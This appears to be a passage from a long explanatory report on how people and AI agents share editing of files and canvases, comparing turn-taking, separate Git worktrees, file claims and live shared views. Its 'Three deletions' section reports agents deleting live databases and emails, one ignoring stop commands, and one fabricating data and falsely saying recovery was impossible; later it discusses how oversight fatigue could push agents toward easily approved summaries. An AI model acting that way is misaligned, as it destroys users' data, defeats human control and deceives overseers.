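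The link between autonomy and speed is an inference, because the databases don't record how many actions came between the last human input and the harm. The researchers also didn't run the same agent on the same task in different setups, which would have tested the link directly. They warn that their counts reflect what people reported, and that the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so newer products may explain part of the contrast. Still, 54 of the 60 cases with no time to intervene were high-autonomy, though such cases make up only about a third of the total.

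### Three deletions

In the best-known case, from July 2025, company founder Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin said that the agent also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly, who writes a blog about software, recounts that Lemkin tried to restore the database anyway and got his data back.

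Lemkin wasn't working on the database alongside the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him discovering the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. The agent's speed probably mattered little, because a person expects no changes during a freeze and has no reason to keep looking. The false claim about recovery then misled him about what he could still do.

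Wang and colleagues report that in 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, while doing a routine task for the company PocketOS, erased the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access key that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletions. Their account doesn't mention anyone working on the database at the time. Almost anyone watching would have been too slow to stop the deletion, but if nobody was watching, a deletion that took nine minutes would have done the same damage. A key that couldn't delete anything would have prevented the loss however fast the agent worked.

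In the other 2026 case, the person was present and trying to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She knew what the agent was doing and what it would do next, so she hadn't lost track of the situation. But her instructions didn't stop it, and the agent's speed determined how many emails she lost during the delay.

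None of these cases involves a person and an agent losing track of each other's changes while editing the same thing, and none of the 12 failure modes is specifically about that. The closest is limited visibility, which includes the case of a user who asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. Collisions between edits may not be rare, though. Wang and colleagues point out that failures seldom reach the databases if organizations catch them internally or nobody notices them, and an overwritten line in a settings file would usually be that kind of failure.

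## The case for taking turns or working on separate copies

The lost update in the online shop happened because the programmer and the agent changed the same file within a few minutes of each other. If only one of them could have changed it during that time, the programmer's save would not have overwritten the agent's 60, and the agent would not have looked for a second cause. A person and an agent can avoid changing the same file at the same time by taking turns or by working on separate copies.

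### De Winter's argument from driving

In the 2022 debate among de Winter and colleagues, de Winter argued that a driver and an automated car should trade control. Abbink wanted them to share it through small forces on the steering wheel and pedals that the driver can feel and overrule.

De Winter argues that people are slow and unreliable, which he says is why designers keep the operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants out of the control loop in critical situations. Automatic emergency braking follows the same principle by braking when the driver hasn't. When a machine already does a task better than a person, involving the person adds their errors. He also thinks drivers gain little from sharing the steering with the car. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane's centre when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres when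 the car helped, and automation can do this task without them.

Sharing also creates conflicts. If the car steers to overtake while the driver steers to stay in the lane, they push against each other through the wheel. Software can try to predict what the driver wants, but it will sometimes be wrong. Lane-keeping assistance pushes on the wheel, and De Winter cites research in which drivers trusted it less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Drivers who get annoyed and switch it off lose its benefits.

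Shared control can also confuse drivers about who is in charge. When the driver happens to steer the same way as the system, the forces on the wheel can be too weak to feel, so the driver can't tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Under traded control, only one of them steers at any moment.

The argument that people are slow and unreliable applies least well to work with AI agents. A driver knows little about staying in a lane that the car doesn't, but the shop's programmer knows that customers are complaining about a frozen page. An agent that alone controlled the settings file might fix the double charges and make the freezing worse. The arguments about conflict and confusion apply better, because these problems arise whenever two parties act on the same state.

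De Winter concedes that drivers who hand over control can lose awareness and rely on the car too much, but he says that serious accidents of this kind are rare and that engineers learn from each one. Petermeijer, the third author, accuses both debaters of choosing their evidence selectively. He objects in particular to de Winter's statistic that human error causes nearly all accidents, because the law holds drivers responsible and so a car that works as designed never gets the blame.

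### Four ways to keep the two apart

In browser agents such as CowPilot, the person pauses the agent, does some steps by hand and lets it continue. When it resumes, an agent that still relies on what it saw before the pause might fill in a form that the person has already sent. CowPilot records the person's steps, which guards against this.

In the shop, the programmer would pause the agent at 10:00, switch on the error log, save the file and restart the agent. The agent would then raise the timeout, and nobody would overwrite its change. But the programmer would also have to close or reload the file, because an editor window that still holds the old text can overwrite the agent's next change, as before. The agent would also stand idle during the pause, even if it had work to do in other files.

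**Separate copies.** The usual tool is the worktree, a feature of the version-control program Git. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls it the cornerstone of parallel work with agents this year. It works as follows:

1. Git creates a second folder from the project's current state, with its own branch, meaning its own line of changes.
2. The agent edits and tests only in that folder.
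3. To merge, Git compares the agent's version and the programmer's version with the one they both started from. It keeps any change that only one side made.
4. Where both sides changed the same lines differently, Git stops, and someone has to choose.

In the agent's copy, the timeout stays at 60 from 10:04 onwards. The agent's test passes at 10:11, so it never adds the harmful 60-second wait to the checkout code. At the merge, only the agent has changed the timeout and only the programmer has changed the error log, so Git keeps both changes. If the programmer had already lowered the timeout from 30 to 10, Git would report a conflict with the agent's 60, and somebody would have to consider both complaints together.

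Working on separate copies also makes it clear who changed what. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) starts each task on a new branch and takes a snapshot of the programmer's uncommitted changes. When it merges, it replays only its own changes. Some tools also stop the agent from changing the original. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while an agent is working in a worktree, Claude Code blocks file edits to the main folder and shell commands that it can't confirm will stay outside that folder.

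A worktree separates only the code, however, so agents in different worktrees can corrupt each other's test data. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that they still share databases, network ports and outside services unless someone separates those too.

With a **claim**, one party announces that it will edit a file, and the others leave that file alone until the claim ends. In *AI agent collisions* (2026), the programmer Adron Hall recommends short leases, which show who is editing something, when they expect to finish and where the result will appear. He would apply them to files and to anything else that several parts of a program rely on, such as the format of the data they exchange.

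If the programmer had claimed the settings file at 10:00, the agent's claim would have failed at 10:04, and the agent could have asked what the programmer was doing there. None of the other methods would reveal the overlap so early. But people don't normally announce that they are opening a file. Their editor would have to claim it for them, and then a file left open over lunch would block the agent for an hour.

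The tool described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records when the agent reads each file. If the file has changed since then, the tool rejects the agent's edit and prompts it to read the file again. The stated purpose is to stop the agent from silently overwriting what the user is typing. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a similar check that compares fingerprints of the file's contents.

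This kind of check would not help the shop. At 10:04 the file hasn't changed since the agent read it, so the edit goes through. At 10:09 the programmer is the one who overwrites, and the check restrains only the agent. At 10:15 the agent edits the checkout code, which nobody else has touched, so the check wouldn't stop that edit either.

A stricter rule would have helped. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that refuses an agent's edit if any file the agent has read has since changed, including files it isn't editing. STORM then gives the agent a list of what is out of date. At 10:15 the list would have sent the agent back to the settings file, where it would have found the 30. STORM tracks file versions through the agents' editing tool, so the programmer's editor would also have to report its saves to STORM.

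### What experiments with several agents found

Researchers have tested most of these methods by having several agents build software together. No person works in the shared environment in any of the experiments below. The experiments measure code quality and how often changes clash, so they can't show whether a person would keep track of the situation.

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) gave two agents one shared folder and tools to claim files, send each other messages and see who was working on what. If both agents type in the same file, the system combines their edits using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing text so that every copy ends up identical, whatever order the edits arrive in. In the main comparison, the agents had ten minutes to write a financial ledger program of at least 15 files. An AI model then scored the result from 0 to 1 against a fixed set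 of criteria.

| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence, one for each phase of the work | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents on separate copies, joined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent alone | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

The lead of 0.213 over separate copies is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence against worktrees because Cho and Lee didn't merge the copies with Git. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the newer file replaced the older one, so the method itself caused a lost update. The comparison shows that two agents who coordinate do better than two who overwrite each other's work. It also doesn't isolate the value of claims, because the increase from 0.588 to 0.669 could be chance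 with so few runs.

Cho and Lee report that no changes clashed in meaning in their main runs, which they contrast with a rate of 5–10% in an earlier system, *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025). In that system, up to five agents typed in the same document at once, and each watched what the others had written instead of claiming whole files. Across 600 runs on six small web programs, working in parallel ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower than working in sequence, depending on the task. The text always merged, but some programs declared the same thing twice or passed the wrong type of data.

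That 5–10% is a rough figure. Pugachev inspected only 60 of the runs by hand, and the same sentence includes figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with 5–10%. AgentRoom also used different tasks and a newer model, so the contrast between 0% and 5–10% is suggestive at best.

AgentRoom's claims are only advisory, so an agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed. In 39 of 65 runs, claims covered every file that changed. The 26 runs with some unclaimed changes scored slightly higher than the others, at 0.67 against 0.58. Cho and Lee suggest that the unclaimed edit is often one agent fixing a problem that is holding up the other, a fix that a strict lock would have prevented.

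Two other teams compared proper Git worktrees with a shared folder, and their results differ. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, found that worktrees scored higher than telling agents in one folder to keep out of each other's files, with 59.1 against 56.1 for writing software libraries and 63.3 against 55.5 for reproducing research papers. Liu and colleagues found that worktrees scored slightly lower for libraries, though the difference was almost zero. Their own system, which keeps all the agents in one folder and refuses outdated edits, scored 82.5 against 63.8 for worktrees. On research papers its lead was only 1.4 points.

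STORM probably does well because an agent whose edit is refused can reread the file and try again within moments. A person would have to stop, work out what had changed and redo the edit. When a person and an agent share files, a sensible version of STORM would therefore refuse the agent's outdated edits but only warn the person about theirs.

### Changes that merge cleanly and still clash

Critics say that working on separate copies only delays the point at which the programmer loses track of the situation. While the programmer and the agent work apart, neither sees what the other is doing, and the differences between their copies don't show up until the merge.

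In the first version of the shop example, the agent's repair relies on a 30-second timeout, but the programmer has meanwhile lowered it to 10 seconds. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and customers may still be charged twice.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give another example. One agent makes a price lookup faster by keeping recent prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated ones. A second agent, working on its own copy of the code, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. This agent doesn't know about the stored prices, so its function doesn't clear them. Each change works alone, but once they are merged, a bulk update can lower a price from 100 to 80 in the database while the shop still shows 100.

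When Git stops at a conflict, people can at least see it, and these conflicts are common. For *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) replayed the merges of 107,026 pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) made by coding agents, and 27.67% had text conflicts. That probably overstates the general rate, because they included only proposals that were still open or had closed without merging. But since people also change those projects, this is the closest of these measurements to the rate of conflicts between a person's changes and an agent's.

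In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) merged pairs of AI agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time. Text conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents. In a later paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects. The gap was narrower, at 28.3% against 43.3%, and could be due to chance.

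File claims would also have failed to prevent the conflict in 79 of the later paper's 167 conflicting pairs, because the two pull requests had changed no file in common. The branches had usually started from different versions of the project. When Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of these pairs from a common starting point, all 48 merged cleanly. They couldn't rebuild the other 31. Someone who uses separate copies can therefore avoid many conflicts by bringing each copy up to date often.

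How often changes clash in meaning is much less certain. Xia and colleagues ran agents on 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a web framework, and merged the results. In 834 runs, only one merge broke something that had worked before. They then built 36 tasks in which one change deliberately altered code that the other relied on, and 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge. Neither result shows how often clashes happen in everyday work, because the first set of changes had already been through human review, which had probably removed the clashes, and the second set of tasks was built to produce them.

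They also found that a short, accurate message about the other change rescued 89 of the 108 runs. In the shop, the message would be "the timeout is now 10 seconds, because the checkout page was freezing". But the researchers generated their messages from the finished change, and a programmer in the middle of work may not write one.

Clashes can also go unnoticed for a long time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a run in which one agent called another's code in a way the code didn't support. This made 34 tests fail, and the fix came 80 minutes later. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent's rewrite removed the other's additions, but the merge had no conflicts.

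Defenders of separate copies can accept all this and still argue that one review, at a time the programmer chooses, is easier than constant tracking. The programmer can skip everything the agent wrote and then replaced. Every change in the agent's copy is the agent's, so they don't have to work out who did what. Their own folder stays as they left it, so the agent's work doesn't make their memory of it out of date. If the review is too much, they can throw the agent's copy away without losing any of their own work.

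None of the studies above had a person do that review, so the reply has not been tested directly. It also depends on the changes in the copy staying small. Ogenrwot and Businge found text conflicts in about 10% of pull requests that changed around 2 lines, and in nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. An agent that works alone all day leaves the programmer with a long list of changes and any conflicts that have built up. Hall adds that the reviewer has to test the combined program, because a clean merge shows only that Git could combine the files. In the shop, that means running a slow payment through the merged code, because each set of changes looks correct on its own.

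### The cost of handing over

Taking turns also has a drawback, because the person needs time to take over. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues that covers 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. A 2022 review by Jansen and colleagues covers 189 studies on how to design the warnings that prompt drivers to do so. De Winter acknowledges that drivers in simulators sometimes fail to take over in time.

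Petermeijer cites early studies in which drivers often made mistakes when they had little time to take over from the car, and he expects mistakes to be uncommon when they have plenty. He therefore recommends traded control where the surroundings are orderly and the car can bring itself to safety if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In city traffic, nobody knows in advance how much time a driver will get, so he wants drivers to share control with the car or at least keep their hands near the wheel.

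Traded control suits most work with AI agents better than it suits driving, because a paused agent leaves the settings file as it is for as long as the programmer needs. A car keeps moving while the driver works out what is going on. Someone who takes over from an agent may need several minutes to understand a half-finished change, far longer than a driver has before a bend. A slow handover from an agent takes time and concentration but is rarely dangerous.

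When an agent's actions can't be undone, a person has as little time to take over as in a car. In one case, an agent permanently deleted emails while the inbox's owner ran to her computer. A pause button helps only if the person reaches it in time. An agent that works on a copy of a database can delete everything in it and leave the original untouched.

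## The case for working together with the agent's changes in view

Separate copies protect each party's work by hiding it from the other until the merge. Some researchers see the hiding as the real problem, and think both parties can keep changing the same file as long as each can see what the other is doing. In the shop, the programmer overwrote the agent's 60 because the editor window still held text from 10:00. A window showing the file as of 10:04 would have prevented that.

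### Steering that the driver can feel

Abbink makes this case for cars in the debate among de Winter and colleagues. He agrees that drivers lose track of automation, but he blames traded control. When driver and car trade control, they communicate only now and then, through a warning, a changed setting or the driver switching the system off. In between, the driver learns little about how close the system is to its limits.

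The kind of sharing he wants instead, through small forces on the wheel, is called haptic shared control. It works like this:

1. The system works out a path and nudges the wheel towards it.
2. The driver feels the nudge and so knows which way the system is steering.
3. The driver goes along with it or pushes against it, and a push doesn't switch the system off.
4. The system can use the push as evidence of where the driver wants to be, and adjust its path.

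His laboratory also built a gas pedal that turns the calculations behind adaptive cruise control into forces on the driver's foot. He compares this to a horse and rider learning each other's limits through touch, but De Winter replies that horse riding may be the most dangerous form of recreation.

The autopilot at Nagoya lacked step 4. The first officer there also felt a force, but when he pushed, the autopilot responded by trimming the other way.

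Abbink limits his claim to cars whose drivers remain responsible when the automation fails. Once a manufacturer takes responsibility, he would have the driver and the automation take turns controlling the car. A programmer who is responsible for the shop's software is in the same position as the responsible driver, so by Abbink's test the programmer should share the work with the agent. Abbink's evidence for the benefits of sharing control comes from simulator studies. Petermeijer finds it plausible that drivers who share the steering stay engaged, but sees little evidence for it so far, and warns that drivers could keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

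### Machines that compensate in silence

The cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the trouble in aviation was poor feedback, not automation itself. He begins with a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the imbalance until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

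Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. For the captain, that is also automation, because someone else is flying. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started looking for the cause.

Norman also describes a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer noticed that they were too low and said so, but the captain rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. Since a crew can lose track of a silent human just as it can lose track of silent automation, Norman concludes that the harm comes from the silence.

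Norman admits the weakest point in his argument, which is that people can miss feedback in plain view. In a third case, an autopilot was correcting for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel in front of three people. They noticed only after one of them mentioned an odd fuel reading. Norman wanted machines to comment the way a good crew chats, rather than sound constant alarms, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how to build this.

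An AI agent can at least write such a comment. At 10:11 in the shop, the agent had recorded the timeout as 60, but a test had timed out after 30. A first officer would have said something like "I set this to 60, but it's still stopping at 30", which would have exposed the lost update before the agent touched the checkout code.

### What the agent has to show

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, respond to the complaint about silence with two requirements. A machine partner must be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable, so that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need. A coding agent that prints every step but ignores a person's edits to its files is observable but not directable.

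Researchers who study people working together on one screen use the term workspace awareness for up-to-date knowledge of what others are doing in a shared workspace and where. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg set out a framework for it in 2002, and Son and colleagues drew on it for their design agents. Applied to the shop, it would ask the agent to show:

- where it is working, with a marker on the timeout line
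- what it is changing, with the 30 visibly turning into a 60
- what it will do next, such as running the slow-payment test
- which changes were its own, with its name on the 60 after the marker has moved on.

A moving marker helps only someone who is watching at the time, whereas the name on the 60 still helps an hour later.

The agent also needs to interpret what the person does. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people who work together seldom spell out their agreement to do so, and instead use subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. The designers who worked with Son and colleagues' first agent wanted it to pick up signals of this kind, and to understand that correcting something meant it had misunderstood and copying something meant they liked it.

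An interface can easily show the wrong thing about an agent's work. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, had 48 people write short essays with an AI that suggested changes. One version waited until the writer asked, another made suggestions as they wrote, and a third also had a cursor that moved through the text and typed its suggestions letter by letter. Writers liked knowing where the AI was working, and one said they could carry on with one section while it dealt with another. But the cursor distracted people, some felt watched, and one stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do.

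The cursor's reading was also simulated. It crept forwards and jumped about according to rules that imitated human readers, while the language model behind it received the text all at once. So the writers probably felt that they understood the AI better without knowing much more about it. A marker in the settings file would be useful only if it showed where the agent was actually making a change.

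### How CLEO tells the designer's changes from its own

CLEO, the second agent that Son and colleagues built, takes spoken requests and works on the Figma canvas in visible rounds, as their first one did. It first writes a plan of a line or two. In each round it picks operations from a set of 38 in Figma, carries them out and checks the result against the plan. Unlike the first agent, it also tries to work out who changed what.

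When CLEO receives a new request, it first compares the canvas with how it looked at the end of its previous run. Because it wasn't working in between, it attributes every difference to the designer.

The designer and CLEO both make changes during a run, so CLEO also looks at the list of operations it has just carried out. If it made a button blue and the button is now green, the designer must have recoloured it. CLEO summarises its own actions and the designer's separately, and uses both summaries in the next round.

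Then CLEO decides whether the plan still holds. It is instructed to "keep the plan unchanged" when in doubt, and to rewrite it only if the designer's edit contradicts the overall goal or points in a fundamentally different direction. It gives spoken instructions priority. It is also instructed not to delete or revert the designer's changes unless the designer asks, and to do only the remaining work if the designer has already finished part of the plan.

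CLEO has to infer all of this because it has no record of who made each edit. According to its instructions, it may miss changes to objects nested inside other objects. It also assumes that it shares the canvas with one person, so it would credit a colleague's edit to the designer. Son and colleagues didn't measure how often it attributes edits correctly.

### The settings file again

Suppose the shop's code editor worked like this canvas, with one live version of each file. At 10:04 the 30 on the programmer's screen changes to 60. At 10:09 the programmer switches on the error log, and only that line changes, because the window no longer holds an old copy that could overwrite the agent's edit. The agent sees that the programmer switched on the log and keeps its plan, since logging has nothing to do with double charges. Its test passes at 10:11, and the harmful 60-second wait never gets into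 the checkout code.

So far, the agent has mostly needed only the live file. It also needs to know who made each change once the programmer lowers the timeout to 10 seconds because the page is freezing. The agent's record shows that it set the timeout to 60, so the 10 must be the programmer's, and the agent may not change it back. It may still need to change its plan, because the repair depends on waiting at least 45 seconds for the payment service. But editing one number looks minor, and CLEO is instructed to keep its plan after minor edits. An agent that treated the edit as minor could leave the 10 alone, find its test failing again and add the 60-second wait to the checkout code. It would then bring back the long wait the programmer wanted to remove, without breaking the rule against reverting the programmer's edit.

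A better agent would notice that the two complaints conflict. It could then look for a fix that works with a short timeout, such as checking whether the first payment went through before sending another, or it could tell the programmer about the conflict. Either response requires judgement about code as well as knowing who typed the 10.

Attribution could even mislead an agent if the programmer's editor still held old text. In the original example, the programmer put the 30 back by accident when saving the file. An agent like CLEO would correctly attribute the 30 to the programmer and then protect it as if the programmer had chosen it.

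### What designers did while CLEO worked

Son and colleagues gave CLEO to 12 professional designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience. After 30 minutes of practice, each had 30 minutes to fill an empty section of a web portfolio and 40 minutes to design a start-up's web page. In a second session, the designers watched clips of themselves and explained what they had been doing. The researchers analysed 255 turns, where a turn is everything CLEO did in response to one request.

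| What the designer did during the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched without stepping in | 179 | 70.20% |
| Left CLEO to it and did something else | 177 | 69.41% |
| Worked at the same time as CLEO, using the canvas | 86 | 33.73% |
| Gave it spoken guidance or a new task | 68 | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 18 | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In 54 of the 86 turns with simultaneous work, the designer also left CLEO alone for a while. In 140 turns, more than half of the total, the designer did nothing but watch or look away.

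Designers often joined in for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In 37 turns they wanted to see or use a result sooner, in 25 they felt that the work was ready for fine detail, and in 11 something half-finished gave them a new idea. This is probably the best argument against having an agent work on a separate copy. A designer who sees the page only at the end can still correct it, but can't get an idea from the half-finished page and build on it while the agent keeps working.

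The figure of 33.73% overstates how often the two worked on the same thing, however. It covers five kinds of behaviour:

- editing the object that CLEO was working on
- finishing a step that CLEO hadn't reached yet
- making a change by hand to show CLEO what to do
- copying parts of its unfinished work for use elsewhere
- duplicating the whole unfinished piece and editing the duplicate.

Copying and duplicating both make a separate copy. Son and colleagues don't break the 86 turns down by behaviour, so a third is an upper limit on how often designer and agent shared the same objects. The designers also moved between sharing and separating within minutes, which suggests that the choice needn't be made in advance.

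### Shared documents and work without turns

Documents are a natural place to share control, since people have edited them together online for years. In *CoWriter* (2026), the person and the agent edit the body of a shared text that stays synchronized. The person can open a panel that shows the agent's reasoning and actions as they happen.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its agents only reply in margin comments, and a person decides whether to insert their suggestions into the text. Thirty people in 14 teams used the system for a week. They treated each agent's profile as belonging to whoever had created it, but they freely used one another's agents and dealt with the resulting comments as a team.

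Agents could also start work by themselves, for instance after a few minutes without activity, but people mostly avoided this. Only 7 of the 67 tasks they set up ran automatically. They accepted 136 suggestions that answered a person's comment and only 16 that an agent had initiated, although agents left hundreds of comments from document-wide tasks. One participant said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents." The agents couldn't change the text without someone's approval, which suggests that people's wariness came from using other tools.

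In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) compared letting a person and an agent act at any time with making them take turns. In the first version, either can change a shared workspace at any time, and each change to the shared part sends a notification to both. The agent can also send a message or choose to wait. The turn-taking version used the same agent but locked the screen while the agent worked.

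Twenty professional travel planners and 20 data analysts tried both versions. The planners rated their satisfaction at 3.95 out of 5 without turns and 3.55 with them, and the analysts at 4.25 and 3.55. In each group, 14 of the 20 preferred the version without turns. A split that size could be chance in one group but is less likely to be chance in both. The quality of the work hardly differed, at 0.84 against 0.81 for the travel plans and 0.81 against 0.79 for the analyses.

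People liked being able to step in, and it didn't hurt the results. The comparison isn't evidence against separate copies, which let the person work the whole time. A locked screen is also stricter than turn-taking in tools such as CowPilot, which let the person pause the agent.

In a larger trial, 99 people did 150 tasks with the free version. Shao and colleagues found that the joint work beat what an agent produced alone from the same request in 66% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. People made 21% to 32% of their moves directly in the workspace and the rest through messages.

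In 40% of these sessions, the agent lost track of the state of the task or the collaboration, for example by treating each request as if it were the first. In 65% it communicated badly, often by working without telling the person what it was doing. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Still, the failures show that an agent can be notified of every change and not take it into account.

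### Seeing the agent and following it

A Figma canvas suits this approach unusually well. One designer in Son and colleagues' first study said, "I don't need to read a paragraph. I just see it creating a button." But nobody can see at a glance what a 60-second wait in the checkout code will do to a page that freezes. In terms of situation awareness, a live view helps people perceive a change, which on a canvas is nearly the same as understanding it. In code, people can perceive a change and still be far from understanding it. Son and colleagues suggest that programmers could refine a function or a test while the agent works elsewhere, but they haven't tried it.

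Their participants were also experts who already used AI tools in their work. A beginner who sees the agent make a mistake may not recognise it.

The researchers also didn't test what the designers knew. They recorded what people did and asked them why, but they didn't stop the work to ask what had changed or who had changed it. No comparison group used CLEO without attribution. Designers stepped in more readily with CLEO than with the first agent, but the two groups were different people doing different tasks, and CLEO also let them interrupt by voice. The study therefore supports the claim that people will work alongside an agent that respects their edits, but it can't show that they keep a better overview by doing so.

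In 76 of the 255 turns, the designers never watched CLEO. Norman later argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors come to expect that it will do its job. The designers gave less worrying reasons for looking away. They did so when their own task mattered more and they already knew what CLEO could do, and they watched closely when it was doing something unfamiliar. Some also timed their glances so that they would finish their part when CLEO finished its own. This is sensible, but it means that the agent's changes must still make sense to someone who missed them.

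CLEO does much more to help itself catch up than to help the designer. When it restarts after a pause, it gets a summary of everything the designer has changed. A designer who returns after a pause sees only the current canvas and messages of under ten words, mainly about what CLEO has just done. CLEO could give a fuller account, because it already summarizes its own actions every round, but it keeps those summaries for its own use. Labelling each object with whoever last changed it would be a small addition and would help designers who had looked away.

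The agent's speed is harder to deal with. CLEO is instructed to carry out as many operations as possible in each round and to prefer "bold, multi-tool action" to cautious steps, which makes each round harder to follow. Son and colleagues didn't test CLEO at different speeds. They expect that when an agent can finish a whole request almost instantly, people may only review the result, because there will be no ongoing work to watch or join.

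## The case for slowing the agent and the case for not following every change

A live view helps only while changes come slowly enough for someone to look at them. At 30 changes a minute, the timeout in the shop's settings file could go from 30 to 60 and back within four seconds. A marker on the line would show a programmer both changes, but the programmer would have no time to ask why either was made.

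Some people conclude from this that the agent should slow to a pace a person can keep up with, and others that the person should stop following each change and judge the final result.

### Building the agent around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think developers have designed agents to suit the agent rather than the user overseeing it. An agent shows its reasoning, commands and plans as it produces them, and the user has to make sense of them while trying to do their own work. They want developers to consider the user's attention as important as the agent's abilities.

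Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to do it. A tired person approves things quickly. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, the agent may drift towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even quicker. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

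Their remedy for developers is mostly deliberate friction, meaning small demands that make a person think before the agent goes on. The agent might ask the person to write down their own view before seeing its recommendation. It might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. At a risky moment it might ask, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" In the shop, the agent's repair rests on the assumption that the program keeps waiting for at least 45 seconds, and a programmer who has just typed 10 would probably see the problem.

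Mitchell and colleagues also want interfaces that help a person regain awareness during and after the agent's run. One of their proposals is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and hand it over as a single set of changes. In a shared folder, this works better than a question at every step, because the edits to the settings file and the checkout code only make sense when seen together.

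The organisations that use agents would do the rest. They would enforce breaks, split long watches into shifts, and rotate people between tasks or have them alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. People would regularly do their own job unaided, so that somebody still understands the work well enough to check it. Managers would drop output targets, which reward quick approval. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use it for other purposes.

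Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of these measures on people who supervise agents. Most of the measures slow the person's decisions but not the agent, which could still make 300 changes between one question and the next. The researchers also concede that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too heavily on AI. Anyone annoyed by the friction can often switch to a tool without it.

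### Fewer agents

A more direct way to slow the work is to run fewer agents. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the programmer to a part of a computer system that can do only one thing at a time. Starting another agent takes one sentence, but someone has to check its work and reconcile it with the other agents' changes. He applies Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job gets when only part of it can run in parallel.

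In an invented example, a job takes an hour with one agent, with 45 minutes for the agent's work and 15 for the person's judgement. If four agents split the agent's work perfectly, the job takes about 26 minutes. With twenty agents it takes about 17, and no number of agents can bring it below the 15 minutes the person needs.

Osmani would therefore run only as many agents as he can review properly, which he thinks is a low single-digit number for most people. In an earlier post, *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), he sets his own limit at three or four. He fixes the length of a session in advance. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each one a task whose output he can review in half an hour. If that is too much, he suggests narrowing the tasks before cutting the number of agents. He also reviews several agents' work in one sitting, because returning to a half-forgotten task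 takes time.

This advice comes from one person's experience, and other people's limits differ. The programmer Simon Willison can review and merge only one significant change at a time, but he also runs other agents on jobs that add little to his load, such as research for prototypes. Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, describes going from a cap of two agents in March to as many as a dozen eleven weeks later, with less strain than before. By then reviewing the code took longer than writing it, so the pace of review was still the limit.

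### Five seconds in a futures market

Slowing an agent can also mean stopping it briefly when something goes wrong. Financial markets do this, and they are a kind of shared environment because every order can change the prices that everyone else acts on.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event now called the Flash Crash. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), on Can Turtles Fly, reprints their summary.

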